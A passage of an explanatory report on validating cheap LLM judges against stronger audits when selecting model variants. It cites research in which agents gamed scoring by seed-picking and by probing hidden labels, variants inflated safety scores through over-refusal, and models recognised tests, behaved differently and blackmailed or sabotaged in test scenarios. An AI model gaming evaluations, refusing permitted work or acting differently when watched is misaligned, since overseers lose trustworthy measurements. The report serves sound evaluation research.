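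Ranking by the safety score alone would therefore have picked the rejected model, which refused many reasonable requests. That ranking was wrong for a team that wants a safe and helpful model, but a team building for a very dangerous setting might accept the extra refusals and prefer that model. The audit may have measured safety correctly in both cases, but safety was only part of what the developers wanted.

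A parallel run on Qwen2.5 72B produced the same result at higher scores. The accepted winner scored 38.66, and all 12 rejected submissions that outscored it had failed the refusal check. The four highest scorers of these had also become worse at grade-school mathematics.

The refusal check is noisy. A submission failed if the lower end of its confidence interval was above a fixed threshold, which was 1.005 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The winner's interval ran from 1.004 to 1.030, so it passed by 0.001. A rejected submission with a better safety score of 42.81 had an interval from 1.011 to 1.061. The two intervals overlap, and both models seem to refuse slightly more than the untrained model. Among hundreds of submissions, some will pass such a check by luck, and the highest scorer that passes may well be one of them.

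These runs had to block other shortcuts besides refusal. A model that produces gibberish also gets a good safety rating, because its answers contain nothing harmful. A model that detects the audit could behave well only while being tested. Chen and colleagues checked for both, and they also rejected any submission that became significantly worse in any of the ten areas. They had to foresee these problems to check for them, so a search could still exploit a shortcut that nobody foresaw.

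In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, so the comparison is not a re-test and may overstate how well the model trained on Sonnet 5's data performed.

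### An earlier search on weak supervision

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used similar agents on a problem with a clearer measure of success. A weak model labels training examples, and a stronger model has to learn from these imperfect labels. The measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

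A value of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The 0.97 came from test data that the agents could not read, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Capping submissions stopped these tricks only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten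 submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified cheating entries. Repeated selection could still have inflated the 0.97, so the tests on new tasks are more informative. Wen and colleagues applied the two best methods to judging mathematical solutions and code, changing only the methods' settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code.

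The mathematics result makes it unlikely that the best method's score was mostly luck. On code, the best method generalized only partly, and the second-best did not generalize at all. The second-best method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics. The best method stayed ahead on both new tasks, so there is no sign that the ranking was wrong, but two methods are too few to say much about the order of the rest.

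Wen and colleagues also found that new data does not always expose a shortcut. On the mathematics task, one agent discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Methods that exploited patterns like this also did well on test questions that were harder or came from a different source, because those questions had the same patterns.

In the last test, at production scale, one method gained 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, it was one of several top ideas. It estimates which weak labels are wrong, and it had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original search. A strong result on small models thus did not carry over in one attempt, but the trial doesn't show that the 0.97 method fails in production.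 Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting preferences from the larger model was too simple, and they did not try richer ones.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also raise a test score by training on examples that resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied what this does to behavior elsewhere. Their tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Kutasov and colleagues then compared several sets of training data:

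| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar situations, with responses that avoid misbehavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with responses that also explain the ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about the same as with 85 million |

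In the advice data, a user has to make the difficult decision and the model only helps them think it through. These examples are much less like the test, yet training on them produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data.

The last two datasets looked equally good on the test score, but a broader automated assessment separated them. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehavior on the held-out measures, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. The low rate of about 1% was real for the situations tested, so this was mainly a failure to generalize. Using the test score to decide between the two datasets would also have led to a poor choice.

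Kutasov and colleagues also warn that after a model is trained on situations like the test, the test no longer reveals misbehavior, even if the model remains just as likely to misbehave elsewhere. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by banning benchmark data from their agents' training sets. Their monitor detected ten attempts to imitate a benchmark's format, none of which reached the top three.

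Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations resembling the test and had a blackmail rate near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on the imitation test cases. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

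More encouragingly, early differences between variants lasted through later training in an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which were trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents started with better alignment scores and kept their advantage as training continued, so a comparison made before this expensive stage correctly predicted which approach would be better after it. Chen and colleagues did not run such a test, so it is unknown whether their winners would keep their lead after extensive training on other tasks.

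## How should development decisions be checked against a stronger evaluator?

The flattery team can't afford to audit every variant, but it can audit enough to check whether its cheap judge selects good ones. The procedure below has six steps, and the fourth accounts for most of the cost.

### Fixing the target before tuning

Before tuning anything, the team should write down which final evaluator it will use and the smallest gap that would change its decision. If it picks the evaluator afterward, it can choose whichever one favors the variant it already likes. Writing this down takes almost no effort and lets the team estimate the resources the later steps will need.

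In the audits by Chen and colleagues, the difference between two methods had a margin of error of about 0.9 points with 100 conversations per method. A team that wants to detect a half-point difference therefore needs a little over 300 conversations per variant. If it can run only 100, it should accept in advance that it can't separate variants less than about a point apart.

### Choosing the proxy on similar variants

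The team then needs a cheap judge that ranks variants like its own. Published benchmarks for judges are a weak guide, because a judge's standing changes with the benchmark. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies on three collections of paired answers. MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred, JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The table gives Cohen's kappa and the judge's rank among the 21:

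| Judge | Price per million input tokens | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.56 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.90 | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 0.451 (8th) | 0.309 (18th) | 0.745 (18th) |
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 | 0.441 (12th) | 0.687 (6th) | 0.880 (3rd) |
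| Minimax M2.7 | $1.00 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, since all 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench and adjacent judges differed by less than 0.01 on average. But noise can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places on JudgeBench. It seems much better at predicting which answer people prefer than at detecting which is correct, so a team whose final evaluator checks facts would choose badly if it relied on MT-Bench. Price isn't a reliable guide either, since GPT-oss costs about a seventeenth as much as GPT-4o and did far better on JudgeBench.

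Norman and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of several judges, including Gemini and DeepSeek, so those judges might rank differently with it on. They also measured agreement on single pairs of answers, which doesn't establish how well a judge ranks systems. So even a well-matched benchmark can only provide a shortlist of judges.

To choose a cheap judge from the shortlist, the team can score a dozen variants from an earlier project with the final evaluator and see which judge ranks them most similarly. At $100 per audit, this costs $1,200, or very little if the audits already exist. The old variants should differ from one another in the same ways the new ones will.

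*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) explains why a proxy should be judged on different users from those it used to pick the winner. The researchers work at Netflix, which tests product changes on random groups of users. They assess a proxy by estimating how much the final metric would have gained if the proxy had decided every past test. But a group that happens to contain very engaged users will score well on both the proxy and the final metric, so a proxy can look good merely because it shares the final metric's noise. To avoid this, they pick the winner using one part of the users and measure its final result on the rest. In 123 past tests, one decision rule looked far better than another when all the data was reused, but the two looked about equal when the data was split.

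A development team has the same problem if its cheap judge and its final judge score the same answers, because a lucky set of answers raises both scores. The team can avoid this by having the two judges score answers to different prompts.

Pairwise judging also requires presenting each pair of answers in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 but favored one position in about 69% of comparisons. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not have revealed this bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of cases for a panel of open models. They scored those cases as ties, which cancels the position bias but also discards any real preference the judge had.

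### Scoring the same items

Every variant should answer the same prompts, and the team should report each difference with its uncertainty. If two variants get different verdicts on a share *q* of *n* prompts, and their scores differ by Δ, then

standard error of the difference = √((*q* − Δ²)/*n*)

When *q* is 10%, a two-point difference reaches two standard errors at about 1,000 prompts. The calculation requires no extra judging, but the team has to store the verdict on every prompt as well as the averages.

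This standard error leaves out the variation between training runs, so a team has to train each recipe several times to know which is better. When the recipes are close, the extra runs may cost more than all the judging.

### Re-scoring across the leaderboard

Suppose the team now has 150 variants, a proxy run costs $2, and an audit costs $100. The team scores all 150 with the proxy for $300. It then audits the ten leaders, ten of the other 140 variants, and the original model as a baseline, for $2,100. The total is $2,400, compared with $15,000 for auditing all 150.

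The ten lower-ranked variants are included to catch good variants that scored poorly on the proxy. The team can choose these ten by sorting the 140 by proxy score, cutting the list into ten groups of 14, and drawing one at random from each group. If it picked them by hand, it would tend to pick variants it already had opinions about.

The next table estimates the gains and costs of this plan. In these estimates, true quality has a standard deviation of two points across variants, and the audit makes no errors. The useful proxy has a bias that also has a standard deviation of two points, while the useless proxy is unrelated to quality. Each gain is the chosen variant's true quality minus the average variant's, and the costs exclude training.

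| Plan | Cost | Gain with a useful proxy | Gain with a useless proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by the proxy alone | $300 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Audit 24 random variants | $2,400 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Proxy for all, then audit 20 and the baseline | $2,400 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Audit all 150 | $15,000 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The mixed plan gets nearly all the possible gain for about a sixth of the price. If the proxy is useless, the team loses only 0.2 points compared with auditing 24 random variants. Real audits are noisy, so the actual gains would be smaller.

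Twenty-one audits can show which leader does best, whether it beats the baseline, and whether the proxy has failed badly. They are less reliable for finding rejected variants that are better than the chosen leader. If 14 of the 140 rejected variants are better, the ten audits of rejected variants have about a two in three chance of including at least one of them. If only one is better, the chance is 7%. Even if none of the ten beats the leader, up to about 35 of the 140 could still be better, at the 95% confidence level.

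The audits also can't measure the proxy's ranking ability precisely. A correlation of 0.6 across 20 variants has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Half of the sample comes from the top of the list, so the sample's correlation may differ from the correlation across all 150 variants. To estimate the overall correlation, the team should count each of the ten lower-ranked variants 14 times, since each represents a group of 14. The audits provide little evidence about close pairs, because the differences among the leaders may be smaller than the audit's margin of error.

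### Repeating the check

A proxy that ranks early variants well may fail later, when the remaining differences in quality are smaller than the proxy's biases. The team should therefore audit a few new variants whenever it starts making a different kind of change. Auditing the current best, the previous best and three random rejects would cost $500 each time.

A team should analyze each round of development separately. If it pools the rounds, the large differences between early variants will make the proxy look reliable for the late ones. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023), which covers online tests, similarly warns that its method, which learns from past tests, may work poorly if the tests change a lot over time.

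The judge can also change, because companies sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues point out. Re-scoring the same 100 old answers at the start of each round would reveal such a change and cost about a dollar.

### An evaluation that decides nothing

The winner's curse also applies to the audits that picked the winner, so the team needs to audit the winner and the baseline again, using scenarios that played no part in any choice, much as Chen and colleagues reserved their Petri audit. The new audits add $200 to the budget.

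Hu and Tang measured how much a small reserved set helps in their loops of instruction rewriting. After 19 rounds, they scored the first and the current instruction on items that the loop had never used, then compared the resulting gain with the gain on 300 other held-out items. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of each estimate in percentage points:

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
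|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 16 unused items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 unused items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For loops that selected instructions on 16 items, measuring the gain on 64 items the loop had not used cut the error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Scoring two instructions on those 64 items took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used. But the true gain averaged only 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 is still too large to confirm a small improvement. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

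With 256 selection items, the loop's own scores overstated the gain by 1.8 points on average but had a smaller error than scores from even 128 unused items. A reserved set much smaller than the selection set therefore removes the bias but can make the estimate less accurate.

These tasks have answer keys, but the flattery team has to score its reserved prompts with the final evaluator, because the cheap judge's biases would affect those scores too. Stricter rules for accepting changes are no substitute for this check, since the ones Hu and Tang tested did not improve whole runs.

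### Correcting the judge with trusted labels

A team can also use a few trusted labels to correct a large number of cheap ones. The usual method, *prediction-powered inference*, estimates the judge's error on the labeled answers and subtracts it:

corrected score = judge's average on the unlabeled answers + average of (trusted label − judge's label) on the labeled answers

Suppose the judge flags 16.4% of 5,000 answers from one variant as sycophantic. People then label 100 other answers from the same variant and find 20 sycophantic ones, while the judge flags 16 of the 100. The difference is four percentage points, and adding it to 16.4% gives a corrected rate of 20.4%.

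The corrected score is unbiased for each variant, so with enough labels from every variant it puts them in the right order.

Dorner and colleagues work out how many labels this saves. If the judge's labels and the trusted ones have correlation ρ on a variant's answers, a set of trusted labels can then give the same precision as a set at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large. This factor is 2.1 for variant A and 2.0 for variant B, whose order the yes-or-no judge reversed. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 360 trusted labels each instead of 740. That is feasible for two finalists, but 150 variants would need 54,000 labels.

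They also prove that the factor can't exceed two when the judge is no better than the system it judges, meaning that its agreement with the trusted labels is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own score. Using the judge then saves at most half of the labels, however many answers it evaluates. When answers are scored as right or wrong and the labeled ones are chosen at random, no other unbiased method can do better.

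Suppose a variant answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge flags all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones, so it agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but half of its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. Dorner and colleagues show that at any level of agreement below 100%, a judge's labels may save nothing.

The limit is looser when judging is much easier than the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges could have a factor of up to four, and a strong judge grading a small experimental model may well meet this condition. In the paper's tests on exam questions and chat answers, however, right-or-wrong verdicts had a factor above two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

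For a safety score, the system's own score is its share of safe answers, so the limit gets harder to escape as the system becomes safer. Once a variant is safe 98% of the time, a judge has to be right about more than 98% of the variant's answers before it can save more than half of the labels.

### Weighing the proxy against the final score

After re-scoring, some variants have both a proxy score and a final score. If the final score comes from only a few conversations, ignoring the proxy wastes information. When the two scores are on the same scale and their errors are independent, each should have a weight proportional to one over its error variance. If the proxy's bias has a standard deviation of two points, the best weights are:

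| Error of the final score | Weight on the proxy | Weight on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 80% | 20% |
| 2 points | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 20% | 80% |

The bottom row requires 16 times as many conversations as the top row. Adding prompts to the proxy would not change the weights much, because the proxy's bias would remain.

Companies that run online experiments have studied this balance in more detail. Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as

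quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the final metric. Suppose multi-turn conversations have a ρ of 0.9 but are so noisy that the variance ratio is 3, while single questions have a ρ of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.1. The conversations then have a quality of 0.45 and the questions 0.57, so the questions are the better proxy. With 16 times as much data for both, the conversations rise to 0.83 and the questions only to 0.60. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test.

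Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 past tests of a recommendation system. A mixture of three proxies whose weights changed with the size of the test had a quality of 0.302, a modest gain over the 0.279 for a mixture with fixed weights.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) covers the case where the experimenter sees both the proxy and the final metric. In 15 tests at Netflix, the proxy was clicks and the final metric plays. With fewer than about two million users per group, the best rule relied entirely on clicks. At five million it put 52% of the weight on clicks, and at 25 million only about 10%. At the larger sizes, where both metrics had some weight, the blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone.

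Chou's simulations also show that when developers rely on the proxy alone, a larger test usually makes them more likely to approve a change that has no effect on the final metric. The change may still increase clicks, and a larger test is more likely to detect that increase. Adding prompts carries the same risk when the judge is biased.

The flattery team can estimate its proxy's bias from the variants it has audited. It should give the ten lower-ranked variants their full weight, since the leaders rank high partly because of errors in their favor. The estimate will be rough, but Chou's weights also came from just 50 product changes.

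### When the evaluators disagree

A single disagreement with the audit is weak evidence against the proxy, since a proxy with 75% decision accuracy misorders a quarter of all pairs. The team should look at the pairs whose audit scores differ by more than both the audit's margin and the smallest gap that matters. If the proxy orders these pairs barely better than chance, the team should stop using it to select variants. If it ranks bad variants below good ones but orders the good ones poorly, the team can still use it to discard the bottom half, then use audits to choose among the rest.

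Sometimes the final evaluator is wrong. For example, its judge may favor models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four, with no judge seeing its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did, with an average of 6.7. For comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, was 1.1 points.

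A judge's bias toward its own model family is easy to confuse with a difference in answer quality. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than it supported the others, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. When Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, both families had a 7.6-point advantage with their own judge.

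Other evidence on family bias is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though this average includes the judges' own answers. In *CoEval* (2026), leaving out every judge from the same company as the model under test changed no ranking and moved scores by at most 0.016. *CoEval* averages over judges from several companies, which probably dilutes the bias of any one of them.

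A judge's preference for its own model family should mostly cancel out when comparing variants of one base model, unless some variants learned to write like the judge. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to text they could predict easily, and this statistically accounted for 61% of the family effect. Agreement between the proxy and the audit is also weaker evidence if their judges come from the same family, so it is worth having another company's judge re-evaluate the audit transcripts.

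According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Reading transcripts for remarks about being evaluated will miss many cases where the model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

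Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more after the researchers removed the models' awareness of the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do.

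Awareness of being tested distorts a ranking only if it affects some variants more than others. The most suspicious case is a variant that trained on conversations resembling the audit and then does much better in the audit than on the proxy. The team can rewrite some scenarios to look more like ordinary use, then audit that variant and its closest rival again. If the lead shrinks on the rewritten scenarios, the original audit probably overstated the variant's performance. Larger models are better at recognizing tests, so this is less of a concern for a model with 2 billion parameters than for a frontier system.

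People should read the transcripts when the evaluators disagree by more than the noise and none of these checks explains why. They should also settle disputes about what counts as misbehavior, such as whether comforting an upset user is flattery. The readers should not know which variant wrote an answer or how either evaluator scored it. Reading 100 transcripts at five minutes each takes over eight hours.

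Human readers can't settle a small gap between variants by reading 50 transcripts of each. At a sycophancy rate of 12%, the standard error of each variant's rate is 4.6 percentage points. Readers also disagree with each other. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two annotators with graduate training in language processing gave the same label to only 266 of the 400 pairs. At least two people should therefore read each disputed transcript, using a written definition of sycophancy.

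Reviewers should read some answers that both evaluators passed as well as the disputed ones, since a fault that both evaluators miss causes no disagreement. AISI took a similar precaution with an automated monitor for detecting cheating by AI models. Its staff tested the monitor on cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed, and they reported its counts as lower bounds.
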